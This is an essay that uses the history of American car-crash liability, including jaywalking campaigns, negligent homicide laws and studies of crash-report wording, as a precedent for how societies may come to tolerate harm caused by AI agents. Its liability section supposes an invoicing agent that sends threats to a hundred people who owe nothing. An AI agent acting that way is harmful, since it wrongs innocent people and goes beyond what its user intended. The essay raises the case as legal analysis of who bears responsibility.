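# Motor vehicle liability as a precedent for how societies will tolerate harm caused by AI agents

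## The question and the legal ideas behind it

Motor vehicle liability is the body of law that determines who pays, and whom the state punishes, when a car kills or injures someone. In the United States it took shape in the first half of the twentieth century, as the car became ordinary transport. At first, many Americans blamed drivers for deaths in the street and called the worst of them killers. In 1913 a *New York World* editorial complained of the car that "we make no effective laws against its misuse" (quoted in Shill, 2021, *Iowa Law Review*). A few decades later, newspapers, courts and insurers treated most of these deaths as accidents. Car makers and motor clubs had campaigned for that change in the press in the 1920s, and insurance had made it easier to accept.

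When a useful machine repeatedly harms people, a society has to decide how much of the harm to treat as wrongdoing and how much to accept in exchange for having the machine. Americans made that decision about the car piecemeal, over decades, and left a long record of how they did it. A similar question has now come up about AI agents, some of whose actions do harm. These are AI systems that take actions such as running code, sending messages or making purchases with little step-by-step human direction.

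### How many people cars kill

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, about a hundred a day (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). It counts deaths within 30 days of a crash. The total was 39,254 in 2024 and 43,230 in 2021, the worst recent year. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, down 2.5% from the same months of 2025. That is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles driven, which the agency correctly described as a near-record low.

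*When Cars Crash*, an article by the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, puts American deaths over the car's whole history at some 3.5 million, according to Legal History Blog's *Engstrom on Cars and Torts* (2018). NHTSA's yearly counts from 2019 to mid-2026 add about 295,000 more. Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026) cites a 2023 NHTSA study that put the cost of crashes to American society at $340 billion, or $1.37 trillion when lost quality of life is included.

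Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025 and remain the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The 21% is the fall in deaths per head of population since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) reports that 92% of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have about 60% of the world's vehicles, and that more than half of all road deaths are among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

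Every country with cars accepts many road deaths in practice, although the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said when the July figures came out that "all road deaths are preventable and none are acceptable." Accepting them is not obviously irrational, because people benefit greatly from driving and a speed limit low enough to prevent nearly every death would take away much of that benefit. Deaths that a society could have prevented without giving up much are harder to justify.

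### One crash, several kinds of law

Suppose a driver who is late for work drives 45 miles an hour on a city street where the limit is 30 and hits a woman in a crosswalk. She survives with a shattered hip, and her medical bills and lost wages come to $200,000.

Two separate proceedings can follow, and either can succeed even if the other fails. The woman can sue the driver in tort, the branch of civil law that lets people claim money from whoever wronged them. She has to show that her account is more likely true than not. The state can also prosecute the driver for a crime. A prosecution aims to punish, so the prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and the woman may get nothing from a conviction.

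Her tort claim would most likely be for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents and crime, lists the elements of negligence in British law, and American courts use much the same list. The elements are that the driver owed her a duty of care, he breached it, and the breach caused her harm and loss. Drivers owe care to everyone on the street, and driving 15 miles an hour over the limit is a breach. The driver need not have meant any harm, since a few seconds of inattention would be enough.

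Criminal negligence requires more. Under the test that the same paper quotes, the driver must have shown "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it amounts to a crime. The test is circular, since jurors decide whether the conduct was criminal by asking whether it was bad enough to be a crime. Their verdict therefore depends heavily on what they think of ordinary drivers, and most jurors are ordinary drivers. If the woman had died, one jury might have convicted the man of manslaughter and another acquitted him on the same facts.

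In a 2018 review of Engstrom's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, John Goldberg argues that everyday negligence is a wrong to the person it injures. In his view, a careless driver who injures someone breaches a duty that parents teach to small children, and a victim who sues is seeking redress from the person who wronged her, which is different from applying to a relief fund. Goldberg grants that much careless driving is not very blameworthy and that the handling of claims is routine. Lawyers and insurance adjusters settle most claims quickly by formula, and the plaintiffs who win at trial generally recover modest sums, $16,000 on average. But he does not think the law of car crashes is just a system for managing the cost of accidents. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) took roughly that view, starting from a social problem and looking for the tools,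 legal or otherwise, that would best reduce it.

Goldberg's worry is serious here, because a society that gives up the idea of a wrong has moved toward treating deaths as a routine expense. But Calabresi's approach can be tougher on industry than Goldberg's, because someone looking for the cheapest way to prevent the next crash has no reason to consider only the driver.

If the driver is instead doing 25, sober and attentive, when a brake line fails without warning, he has taken reasonable care, so a negligence claim against him fails. He would still have to pay under strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with explosives, but generally not to driving. The case for applying it here is that the woman did nothing wrong and the driver chose to put a dangerous machine on the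 street. The case against is that he could not have driven any better, so making him pay would not improve his driving, though it might lead him to drive less.

The woman may do better suing the company that made the car. Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product. The brake line may have left the factory cracked, the designers may have run it where stones could cut it, or the manual may have failed to warn that it needed replacing. For the cracked part, American courts generally impose strict liability. For the bad layout, they usually ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to asking whether it was negligent. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the law on car makers as primarily negligence-based. The article also explains the economic appeal of making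 car makers pay for crashes more broadly. They would have to charge enough to cover the cost, so car prices would reflect the damage that cars do.

A suit against a manufacturer can also uncover facts that nobody else has found. Goldberg describes the case of Brooke Melton, who died in 2010 in a Chevrolet Cobalt. Her parents and their lawyer discovered that the ignition switch could let a key on a heavy key chain slip out while the car was moving, which cut off the power steering, brakes and airbags. Some General Motors engineers had known, and NHTSA had not acted on data suggesting a problem with the airbags. After the suit, General Motors received a large fine, reorganized its engineering division and set up a compensation scheme.

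A judgment is worth only what the defendant can pay. If the speeding driver has $25,000 and no insurance, the woman can collect at most $25,000 of her $200,000 award. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. His poverty also weakens his reasons to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $100 a year and lowers the chance of an injury like hers by one in a thousand. It is worth buying because it prevents $200 of expected loss (0.001 × $200,000). But the driver can lose no more than $25,000, so the precaution saves him only $25, and he will skip it if he considers only money.

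Insurance pays the woman, up to the policy's limit, which is one reason states came to require it. It also brings moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. With full cover, the same $100 precaution saves the driver nothing unless his insurer charges careless customers more or leaves them part of the bill. Moral hazard is limited on the road because the driver could be hurt in a crash himself, but a company whose machine operates far from its offices doesn't face that risk.

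### Who stands behind an AI agent

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, and its inclusion criteria help define the term more precisely. A system had to work with little oversight and pursue a broad goal by taking at least three steps on its own with outside software tools. It also had to be able to change things on a computer, beyond conversing with its user, and follow loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks. The difference from a chatbot matters for liability because an agent can cause harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website, while a chatbot usually causes harm when a person acts on what it has written.

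A small firm might tell an agent to chase its unpaid invoices, and the agent might send threats to a hundred people who owe nothing. The developer is the company that built the underlying AI model. The deployer is the company that uses the model in a product or business, in this case an invoicing service. The user is the person at the firm who typed the instruction. One company can fill more than one of these roles, as OpenAI does with its ChatGPT Agent, but the roles are often separate. HubSpot, a business software company, sells an agent builder that runs on OpenAI's models and that customers configure themselves. Staufer and colleagues observe that with such products, neither the platform nor the customer fully controls or sees what the other has contributed.

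A driver was in control of the car when it crashed, but it is hard to say who was in control of the agent. The developer and the deployer had finished their work before the agent sent the threats, and the user may not have been watching. Two of the five browser-based agents in the index gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun.

That makes negligence awkward to apply, because a person is normally negligent only if they could have foreseen the harm. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out, but a single instruction may set off hundreds of decisions that the user never considered. The same paper predicts that negligence claims against users will become easier as agents' typical failures become widely known. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), courts look for the user's control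 over the output and the developer's ability to foresee uses and harms. Courts can usually find someone responsible when at least one of these is clear, but with agents both may be missing.

Some scholars argue that strict or product liability should apply instead. *Acting with AI* (2026) opposes this as a general solution and proposes that courts reconstruct how the human and the system divided the planning. It concedes that strict liability serves victims better when the evidence needed to do this is truly unavailable, but adds that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. The hundred people in the invoice example would have no logs.

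### Five signs of normalization

Normalization happens when people come to treat a recurring, preventable harm as an ordinary part of life that calls for no special blame or change. Outsiders can see five signs of it in newspapers, court records, insurance payments and the machines themselves. The table describes each sign for a road death, and we can look for the same signs in harm caused by AI agents.

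| Sign | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral language | Reports speak of an "accident", as if nobody had done anything | Reports name who did what |
| Blame on the victim or user | The inquiry ends with a careless pedestrian or a driver's mistake | The inquiry goes on to the vehicle, the road and the employer |
| Weak criminal sanction | Gross carelessness brings a small fine or no charge | Courts punish it like other killings of similar gravity |
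| Payment well below the loss | The family receives a fraction of what the death cost it | Compensation comes close to the loss |
| No change in design | The same car meets the same street at the same speed the next day | Someone alters the car, the street or the speed |

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Some crashes are accidents, some pedestrians step out without looking, and a light sentence may fit a slight fault. A maker may leave a design unchanged because no affordable change would have helped. A single sign is therefore weak evidence, and the case for normalization grows as several appear together around a harm that people knew how to prevent. Some signs can also appear without others, as when a country compensates victims well but never makes its roads safer.

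The death toll can fall while a society goes on tolerating the deaths that remain, so it is not one of the signs. NHTSA's near-record low was real progress, but 16,750 people still died in six months. Tolerance need not be permanent, however. The United Nations declaration that accompanied the WHO's figures in July 2026 commits governments to build roads and vehicles on the assumption that people will make mistakes, and to keep the resulting crashes survivable. A government that did so would counter both the habit of blaming the user and the neglect of design.

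### What a precedent can show

The history of the car is a single case, and people choose it already knowing how it ended. Airliners also killed their passengers, but investigators examined those crashes one by one and regulators made manufacturers change the aircraft. Societies have evidently responded in different ways to useful machines that kill, so the car's record alone is not enough to predict what will happen with AI agents.

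A historical precedent can show causes and how they worked. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear regulation. Hatz concludes that these comparisons can inform policy, although critics often attack proposals based on them because the two technologies differ so much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the way oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data, but states that it is not suggesting that AI companies share their motives or that AI will follow the same path.

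We can test the comparison between cars and AI agents by checking whether the parts of a mechanism exist in both settings. Insurance, for example, could reduce anger over car deaths only because injured people could usually find out who had hit them and that person had a policy. Whether it can do the same for AI agents depends on victims being able to trace the agent and on someone having insured it, both of which can be checked. Other features of the car have no close counterpart. A bad driver endangers the people on one stretch of road, but nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued depend on three families of models, so one fault could appear in many products in the same week. Harm that happens all at once might provoke more anger than the same amount spread over a year, and the history of ordinary traffic deaths offers little guidance on that.

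## How the car industry shifted blame, 1923–1925

In 1920 a pedestrian in an American city could cross most streets wherever he liked, and a driver who hit him could expect judges, juries and newspapers to side with the pedestrian. By 1930 most city people agreed that a pedestrian who got in the way of cars was a jaywalker. In *Street Rivals* (2007), the historian Peter Norton argues that car makers, dealers and motor clubs, who together called themselves motordom, deliberately worked to bring about this change. In his account, a vote in Cincinnati in November 1923 convinced them that they had to act.

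### The driver as intruder

New York's highest court said in 1913 that everyone knew a car's size and weight could make it "a most serious danger," according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. A New York City traffic judge said in 1923 that driving was a privilege the state could withdraw, not an inherent right. A judge struck down a rule in Joliet, Illinois, that required pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A safety expert reported in 1923 that the average juror made the car owner pay no matter who was responsible, though juries were less willing to convict drivers of crimes. The *New York Times* held in 1920 that pedestrians had no legal or moral duty to take "all possible care."

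Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were children under 16, according to *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode that includes an interview with Norton. Cities built monuments to the dead children. In 1923, a St. Louis newspaper printed a cartoon of a driver kneeling before the grille of a car and offering it a bowl of children's bodies, as the Ammonites were said to have sacrificed children to their god Moloch.

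Speed was the car's main attraction and also the main complaint against it. Most people, including many motorists, thought that anyone who drove faster than a horse was responsible for the consequences. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour, at which a car had little advantage over a carriage.

Some officials also blamed pedestrians. Lawrence Fish, a Brooklyn traffic judge, told a newspaper in December 1922 that the causes of the rising death toll included drunk and incompetent drivers, speeding and bad brakes. He added that pedestrians were often at fault for not looking both ways, according to American Car Historian's *New York City in the 1920s*.

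### The Cincinnati vote

Police could hardly enforce such low limits, so some city people wanted every car to have a governor, a device that caps speed. In 1923, petitions in Cincinnati gathered 42,000 signatures, equal to more than a tenth of the population, for an ordinance requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. A police seal would have protected the device, and tampering with it would have been an offense. Norton told 99% Invisible he could not swear that all the signers were real people.

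Local car businesses paid for a large campaign against the ordinance. The *Cincinnati Enquirer*, which ran a lot of advertising from car dealers, told readers that "men, not machines" caused accidents. On November 6 voters rejected the ordinance by seven to one, according to the *Enquirer*'s headline the next morning.

That margin is hard to reconcile with the petitions. If all 42,000 signers had voted yes, a seven-to-one defeat would have required 294,000 votes against, in a city of fewer than 420,000 people, children included. Most of the signers must have stayed at home, changed their minds or had no vote. The campaign may have persuaded them, or many may have signed in anger about the deaths and then decided they did not want a car that cut out at 25 miles an hour. Governors still had support after the vote. In a survey of police chiefs published in 1926, 318 favored them and 161 opposed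 them, although the limits the chiefs suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

The industry had won easily, but the petition had frightened it. Norton thinks the experience taught motordom that it would have to fight for the car's place in the city. A review of his book *Fighting Traffic* on the blog Automobile and American Life (2009) also mentions a drop in car sales in 1923 and 1924. A speed governor would have changed the car's design, and the industry wanted people to see recklessness as the problem instead. Norton pointed out to 99% Invisible that pedestrians could be reckless too.

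### Report forms and statistics

A month after the vote, Charles Price, a safety expert, told car makers that opinion about accidents was still forming and that a group such as their own industry could take the lead. George Graham of the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce (NACC), which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, accepted the challenge. He objected that newspapers sometimes listed "automobile deaths" whether or not the driver was responsible, and said that in many cases the driver was "a much-to-be-pitied victim".

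The NACC launched an accident news service in 1924. It gave newspapers blank forms on which reporters recorded the details of local crashes. The NACC used the completed forms to decide who had been at fault, then sent the papers statistics and its own proposals for preventing accidents. If the plan worked, the NACC would replace the National Safety Council as the most influential authority on traffic accidents. Any industry that compiles its own accident statistics can influence who gets blamed in the same way, including the industry that makes AI agents.

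Graham announced the finding in a speech on February 14, 1924, before any completed forms had come back. He said that in most car accidents "the fault is with the pedestrian rather than with the automobile driver." His statistics are poor evidence for this claim, because the people assigning the blame had a financial interest in the answer and had already announced it. He could still have been right, since some pedestrians did walk into traffic without looking.

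Popular versions of this story claim more than Norton's research does. Streetsblog California's *How Media Help Build Car Culture* (2020) describes a wire service that wrote crash stories clearing the driver and blaming the pedestrian. Norton's article describes forms, statistics and safety proposals, with newspapers still writing their own stories.

Motor clubs published their own figures. From 1923, the Chicago Motor Club bought space in the *Chicago Tribune* and attributed "almost 90%" of collisions between cars and people to reckless pedestrians. According to a news item of the time, *Blame Placed on Jay Walker*, M. O. Eldridge of the American Automobile Association (AAA) used New York police records. The police had found no cause for about half of 7,327 accidents involving private cars, and Eldridge thought it "but fair to presume" that the injured person was to blame in more than half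 of those. If Eldridge reported the police figures correctly, the police had blamed the injured person far more often than the driver in the accidents where they did find a cause. This is hard to reconcile with Norton's account, in which police usually sided with pedestrians.

By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a magistrate in New York's traffic court, had noticed that it was "the fashion" to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. He suspected that the industry was using these figures to hide its own failings and reduce pedestrians' legal rights.

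### A word for the careless pedestrian

"Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin. A 1911 Kansas City cartoon showed jaywalkers as people who dawdled on the sidewalk and blocked others. Motorists used the word for people who got in the way of cars, and safety campaigns spread that meaning. In Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn but was now dangerous. One Michigan couple collected about 15 of the cards by crossing everywhere except the crosswalks. The word was a real insult. In 1915, when New York's police commissioner tried to apply it to anyone who crossed mid-block, the *New York Times* called it "truly shocking."

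Norton searched five large newspapers for the word "jaywalker." He found 119 articles using it in all the years through 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone. A standard American dictionary first included the word in 1924, defining a jaywalker as someone who crosses a street without observing the traffic regulations for pedestrians.

The increase is striking, but 124 uses in five newspapers is about one every two weeks in each. Norton notes that the word was still rare. He believes its rise reflects similar growth in a much larger group of articles that blamed pedestrians without using the word, but he gives no count of those articles. Some of the increase may also come from ordinary local reporting, because one of the five papers was the *Los Angeles Times* and Los Angeles passed a law against jaywalking that November.

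### Los Angeles

Rules alone had not changed pedestrians' behavior. In Kansas City, women had hit policemen with their parasols for trying to keep them out of the roadway. Los Angeles pedestrians had ignored police orders not to cross diagonally. They also ignored the signs against jaywalking that the Automobile Club of Southern California put up at its own expense in 1923, before the word was in the traffic code.

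The club then helped write a better law. In 1922 it had joined other groups, including the streetcar companies, in the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, which car interests dominated. The commission's president, Paul Hoffman, was the top regional salesman for the car maker Studebaker. In July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old who was finishing a Harvard doctorate on city government, to draft an ordinance. The city council approved it in November, and it took effect in January 1925. Pedestrians downtown had to stay within the crosswalks and obey the signals, or pay a fine. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to stop oncoming cars. McClintock said that the old common law rule of equal rights in the roadway "must give way before the requirements of modern transportation."

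E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club ran the publicity for the ordinance. The club persuaded the city to delay enforcement, and in the week before it began, every radio station in Los Angeles broadcast nightly talks on the new rules. The police then mostly blew whistles at offenders, who had to walk back to the curb in front of an amused crowd. Lefferts thought that "the ridicule of their fellow citizens" worked better than any other method. The ridicule taught onlookers as well as offenders, and whistling instead of fining kept cases away from judges, who might have found that the ordinance conflicted with common law. The police arrested at least two pedestrians who fought back. A year later a reporter found that pedestrians were obeying the signals and that the police now routinely arrested jaywalkers.

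The ordinance offered pedestrians something in return. The club proposed a bond issue to build tunnels for children walking to school, voters approved it, and the club picked the first forty sites. The tunnels protected children and, as Lefferts acknowledged, let cars move faster. Pedestrians also gained the right to stop cars with a raised hand, but this helped them much less. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody had been hurt using it, because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

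Lefferts presented the method to the National Safety Council in 1927, and car interests promoted it through the US Department of Commerce. The ordinance became a model for cities across the country. Washington had already made Eldridge, the AAA executive, its traffic director in 1925, and its police arrested 83 pedestrians in one drive that December. Forty-five came to court, where the judge found them all guilty and let them go once they had joined a "Careful Walkers' Club" that he founded on the spot.

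### How much the industry caused

The industry's role is clearest in Los Angeles, where car interests hired the author of the law and organized the publicity for it. Its influence on newspapers is much harder to establish. Roy Chapin of the car maker Hudson recalled that around 1910 the *Chicago Tribune* refused to name any make of car in print. Chicago dealers withdrew their advertising together, and the paper soon gave in. But advertisers did not control all of the paper's opinions. In 1927 it suggested in an editorial that a so-called jaywalker was probably "a fairly alert frontiersman trusting to his instincts."

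In his notes, Norton names the *Cincinnati Enquirer* and the *Los Angeles Times* as papers that favored their car advertisers, but says that a definite link between the advertising and the editorial line cannot be proved for either. He adds that the Los Angeles coverage may simply have matched what readers thought. Cobb, his main witness to a change of tone in the press, only suspected that the industry was behind it.

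Several of the events also came too early for Cincinnati to have caused them. Kansas City began arresting jaywalkers in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a page of history excerpts. In Syracuse in 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus denounced jaywalkers through a megaphone. Drivers had already worked out for themselves the argument that the American industry later organized and paid for, and motorists in Europe were making it too. In *Autophobia*, Brian Ladd quotes a German motor magazine of 1909 that blamed many accidents on people who would not adapt to the car, and on parents who let children play in the street as if cars did not exist.

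Other historians give more weight to those drivers. In *I Could Not Travel Both*, Blanke (2010) argues that motorists valued the freedom of driving and used it to justify the growing danger to themselves and others, and that education, engineering and policing did little to change those values. Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, concluded that the public there chose the car over mass transit. Ladd describes a large middle class that wanted to travel quickly and independently before it could buy a practical car. Even Lefferts conceded that his rules were not very hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population. A council may favor drivers without any campaign if most of the city's voters drive or hope to.

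Norton replies that people's choices depended on their options. Once a city had cleared its streets and rebuilt them for cars, driving became the sensible choice, and historians then mistook the result for a love affair with the car. His later article *Persistent pedestrianism* (2019) follows the many Americans who resented and resisted the car's priority from the 1920s to the 1960s, though it does not deny the car's attractions. Streetsblog USA's *Why Americans Don't Walk* (2025) offers a modern version of the argument, noting that Americans who holiday abroad predictably choose walkable places. I would not rely on that evidence, since people enjoy many things on holiday that they would not choose to live with.

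Other countries adopted cars without the NACC, so they offer a rough test of its influence. Emanuel and Hilliard (2025) coded 466 photographs of Stockholm streets from 1880 to 1939, showing more than 3,000 pedestrians. They found that as car traffic grew, people on foot moved from the roadway to the sidewalk, and the number of children in the streets fell sharply. Stockholm had its own safety campaigns and pedestrian rules, so the comparison is imperfect. But Emanuel's *Controlling walking in Stockholm during the inter-war period* shows that police, engineers, politicians and road users' organizations there disagreed about how far to favor motorists. *Crossing the Road in Britain, 1931–1976* (2017) reports that British governments generally relied more on better crossings and appeals to good sense than on enforceable rules about crossing the road.

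More cars would probably have forced most American pedestrians off busy roadways even without a campaign by the industry, if only because the cars could kill them. Car ownership explains much less about why American cities made it an offense to cross in the wrong place. The industry seems to have made the most difference to these laws, by turning a habit that people were adopting out of fear into a legal duty, so that a pedestrian who broke it could be blamed for his own injury.

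### How crash reports affect readers

Graham's plan assumed that newspaper coverage could change whom readers blamed. Researchers have since tested that with modern crash reports. Kelcie Ralph and colleagues first reviewed 200 American news articles, half about pedestrians and half about cyclists. Only 65% of the sentences analyzed identified who or what hit the victim, and 81% of those named the car rather than the driver, according to Streetsblog LA's *Six Ways the Media Is Still Blaming the Victim* (2019).

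Tara Goddard, Ralph and colleagues then ran an experiment, published in 2019, in which 999 people each read one of three accounts of a car hitting a pedestrian, as Gizmodo Australia reported. The first resembled ordinary coverage, calling the crash an "accident" and mentioning the pedestrian's dark clothing. The second made the driver the subject of the sentences, and the third added crash statistics and a description of the road. The second version reduced blame for the victim by 30% compared with the first, according to BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for journalists. Readers of the third version shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road and were more likely to support lower speed limits and street redesign, as Hannigan (2021) explains in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*.

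Von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters* (2025), repeated the experiment with 1,537 people in Germany, using an invented story about a driver who kills a man on a city street. The first version was headlined "Pedestrian hit by car" and the second "Driver hits pedestrian." The third added that five pedestrians had died in the city that year, that the street had no crossing and that drivers there often broke the speed limit.

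| Result | Ordinary wording | Driver-focused wording | Driver-focused, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of blame on the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Average share of blame on the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Average share of blame on other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who wanted no penalty, if a court found against the driver | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Readers who would revoke the driver's license | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
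| Readers who supported a safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

The first two versions gave readers nearly the same facts, so the difference between them is the fairest measure of the effect of wording alone. The change in wording shifted about four and a half points of blame from the pedestrian to the driver, a relative drop of only 9% in the pedestrian's share and much smaller than the American figure. Part of the gap may be due to the pedestrian's dark clothing in the American story, a detail the German story did not include.

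The third version had larger effects, but it changed the evidence as well as the language. It left out a statement that the driver had "overlooked" the pedestrian, and it added that drivers often speed on the street, which is a good reason to blame the driver more. Support for campaigns teaching pedestrians to cross safely fell from 52.5% to 47.6%, and support for more policing of drivers rose from 65.4% to 70.9%. The increase in support for safer street design was not statistically significant. The group that read the third version also included more Green voters and fewer supporters of the far-right AfD, which could explain some of the differences in policy support.

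These readers answered questions immediately after reading one story, whereas Americans in the 1920s read about crashes for years, so the effect sizes do not apply to them. But facts about the street and about other crashes affected readers' answers much more than grammar did. Graham had also offered newspapers statistics and an explanation that blamed pedestrians for accidents.

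## Why killing by car became a lesser crime

Michigan created a lesser charge for killing with a vehicle in April 1921, more than two years before the Cincinnati vote frightened the car industry, so the press campaign of 1923 and 1924 cannot explain everything that came to favor drivers. Parliament created a similar charge for Britain in 1956. In both places juries had been reluctant to convict drivers of manslaughter, the usual charge for killing someone through gross carelessness, and a milder charge seemed likely to produce more convictions. New York City made it a crime in 2014 to injure a pedestrian through ordinary carelessness, but the police have seldom used the law.

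### Michigan's law of 1921

Careless killing on the road was manslaughter long before there were cars. The English jurist Matthew Hale wrote that a carter who ran over a child he had carelessly failed to see was guilty of manslaughter, and a court at Newgate convicted such a carter in 1672. If the child had run out too suddenly for the carter to stop, the death was an accident. The Michigan Supreme Court quoted Hale in *People v. McMurchy* (1930), which settled whether the state's 1921 law was constitutional.

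That law created the crime of negligent homicide, which applied to anyone who caused a death by driving too fast or carelessly, "but not wilfully or wantonly". The maximum penalty was five years in prison and a $1,000 fine. Every manslaughter charge over a driving death included the new crime, so jurors who acquitted a driver of manslaughter could still convict him of negligent homicide. The courts read the law as covering negligence that was more than slight but less than gross.

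According to the charge, McMurchy drove up to a Detroit intersection at 35 miles an hour in July 1928, did not slow down or signal, and hit a car whose driver, Caroline Plunkett, died. The trial judge threw out the case, reasoning that drivers could not know whether they were guilty under the negligent homicide law until a jury told them. The state supreme court struck out a phrase in the law that took power away from judges but upheld the rest. It reasoned that jurors who could recognize gross negligence could also recognize a lesser degree of it. The justices said it did not concern them whether "negligent homicide" was a euphemism for a lesser manslaughter. They paid more attention to the 2,205 deaths from car accidents that Detroit's police had recorded since the start of 1922, and to a driver who had killed two people on separate occasions.

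The court thought the legislature had made the law tougher, since it now reached drivers whom manslaughter did not cover. Karaba (1950), in *Negligent Homicide or Manslaughter*, agreed, but also described the law as a way around reluctant juries. Jurors did not want to make a felon of someone who had only been negligent. They associated the word "manslaughter" with brutality and thought the sentences were too long. Both accounts can be right, because the new law made moderately careless drivers criminals and also gave grossly careless ones the chance of a milder verdict. Neither the court nor Karaba counted how often juries chose the milder verdict, so it is hard to say which effect was larger.

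By 1950 about 25 American jurisdictions had special laws for killing by car. Maximum penalties varied widely but averaged about six months in jail and a $500 fine. In Wyoming a driver faced up to 20 years for manslaughter but only up to one year for negligent homicide. Michigan later cut its own maximum to two years. The overlap between the two crimes also produced odd results. Indiana's supreme court overturned a driver's conviction for reckless homicide, the lesser crime, because prosecutors could not prove their claim that his brakes were defective, even though he had been driving at 89 miles an hour. The next year it upheld a manslaughter conviction on evidence that a driver had merely exceeded a 30-mile-an-hour limit.

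If jurors were already sparing drivers before Michigan's 1921 law, the industry's campaign did not cause their leniency. The evidence for this early leniency is thin, since Karaba wrote almost thirty years later and relied on a 1938 article for what jurors thought. But it fits the safety expert's 1923 report that juries made car owners pay for accidents and were less willing to convict drivers of crimes. People could side with the pedestrian and still not want to send the driver to prison. Motordom may therefore have strengthened a sympathy that many jurors already felt. It could also have helped similar laws pass in Vermont in 1925 and New Hampshire in 1931, although growing car ownership would also have pushed legislators that way.

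### Britain's law of 1956

The Road Traffic Act 1956 created the offense of causing death by dangerous driving, with a maximum of five years in prison and an automatic driving ban. In July 1962 Ronald Bell, a Conservative member of Parliament, moved to repeal it. Bell and Ernest Marples, the transport minister who opposed him, agreed that the government of the day had created the offense to get more convictions, because juries had been reluctant to convict motorists of manslaughter. Hansard (1962), the official record of debates, includes the figures Marples gave.

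| Year | Offense | Charges | Convictions | Share convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Manslaughter | 62 | 12 | 19% |
| 1954 | Manslaughter | 57 | 13 | 23% |
| 1955 | Manslaughter | 62 | 12 | 19% |
| 1959 | Causing death by dangerous driving | 345 | 228 | 66% |
| 1960 | Causing death by dangerous driving | 405 | 257 | 63% |

The lower charge clearly produced more convictions for causing a death, but it is less clear that it convicted drivers who would otherwise have gone free. Charges rose about sixfold, so prosecutors must have been using it in many cases they would earlier have charged only as dangerous driving, a lesser offense with a two-year maximum. Even in 1953, 29 of the 62 manslaughter charges had ended up as dangerous driving. Niall MacDermot, a lawyer and Labour member, suggested that juries would have convicted just as often for dangerous driving. Marples disagreed but offered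 no figures.

The 1956 law was therefore lenient only compared with manslaughter. It was much harsher on drivers who would previously have been charged with dangerous driving, and Bell objected to this. He withdrew his motion, and the only reason he gave was that he had brought it so late in the bill's progress.

### Jurors who drive

Lawyers have usually explained juries' reluctance to convict by saying that jurors see themselves in the defendant. A juror who drives has probably glanced away from the road at a bad moment and got away with it. If doing the same makes the defendant a killer, only luck has kept the juror from being one, so he acquits. Legislators who want convictions create a charge with a less shameful name and a shorter sentence, and he convicts on that. Bell thought jurors had been right not to imprison people for bad driving, because the people who did it were "ordinary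 human beings, good family men".

The clearest evidence that this kind of sympathy changed the law comes from New York in 1934, when every traffic violation was still a misdemeanor. Francis Bergan, an Albany judge, told the governor that there had been 1.3 million traffic charges in three years. Almost every driver had a criminal conviction or would soon have one, and traffic made up three-quarters of all misdemeanor cases. The legislature responded by creating a non-criminal offense called the "traffic infraction". Judge Wilson recounts this history in a separate opinion in *People v. Torres* (New York Court of Appeals, 2021). Bergan was mostly concerned with petty offenses such as parking too far from the curb, and nobody was proposing to excuse killing. But the legislature did change what counted as a crime because so many respectable people were breaking traffic laws.

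The evidence is weaker for jurors, because Karaba, Bell and Marples all inferred jurors' motives from their verdicts. A juror who had never driven might also have thought that manslaughter was the wrong word for a moment's inattention, or that Illinois's maximum sentence of 14 years was too long.

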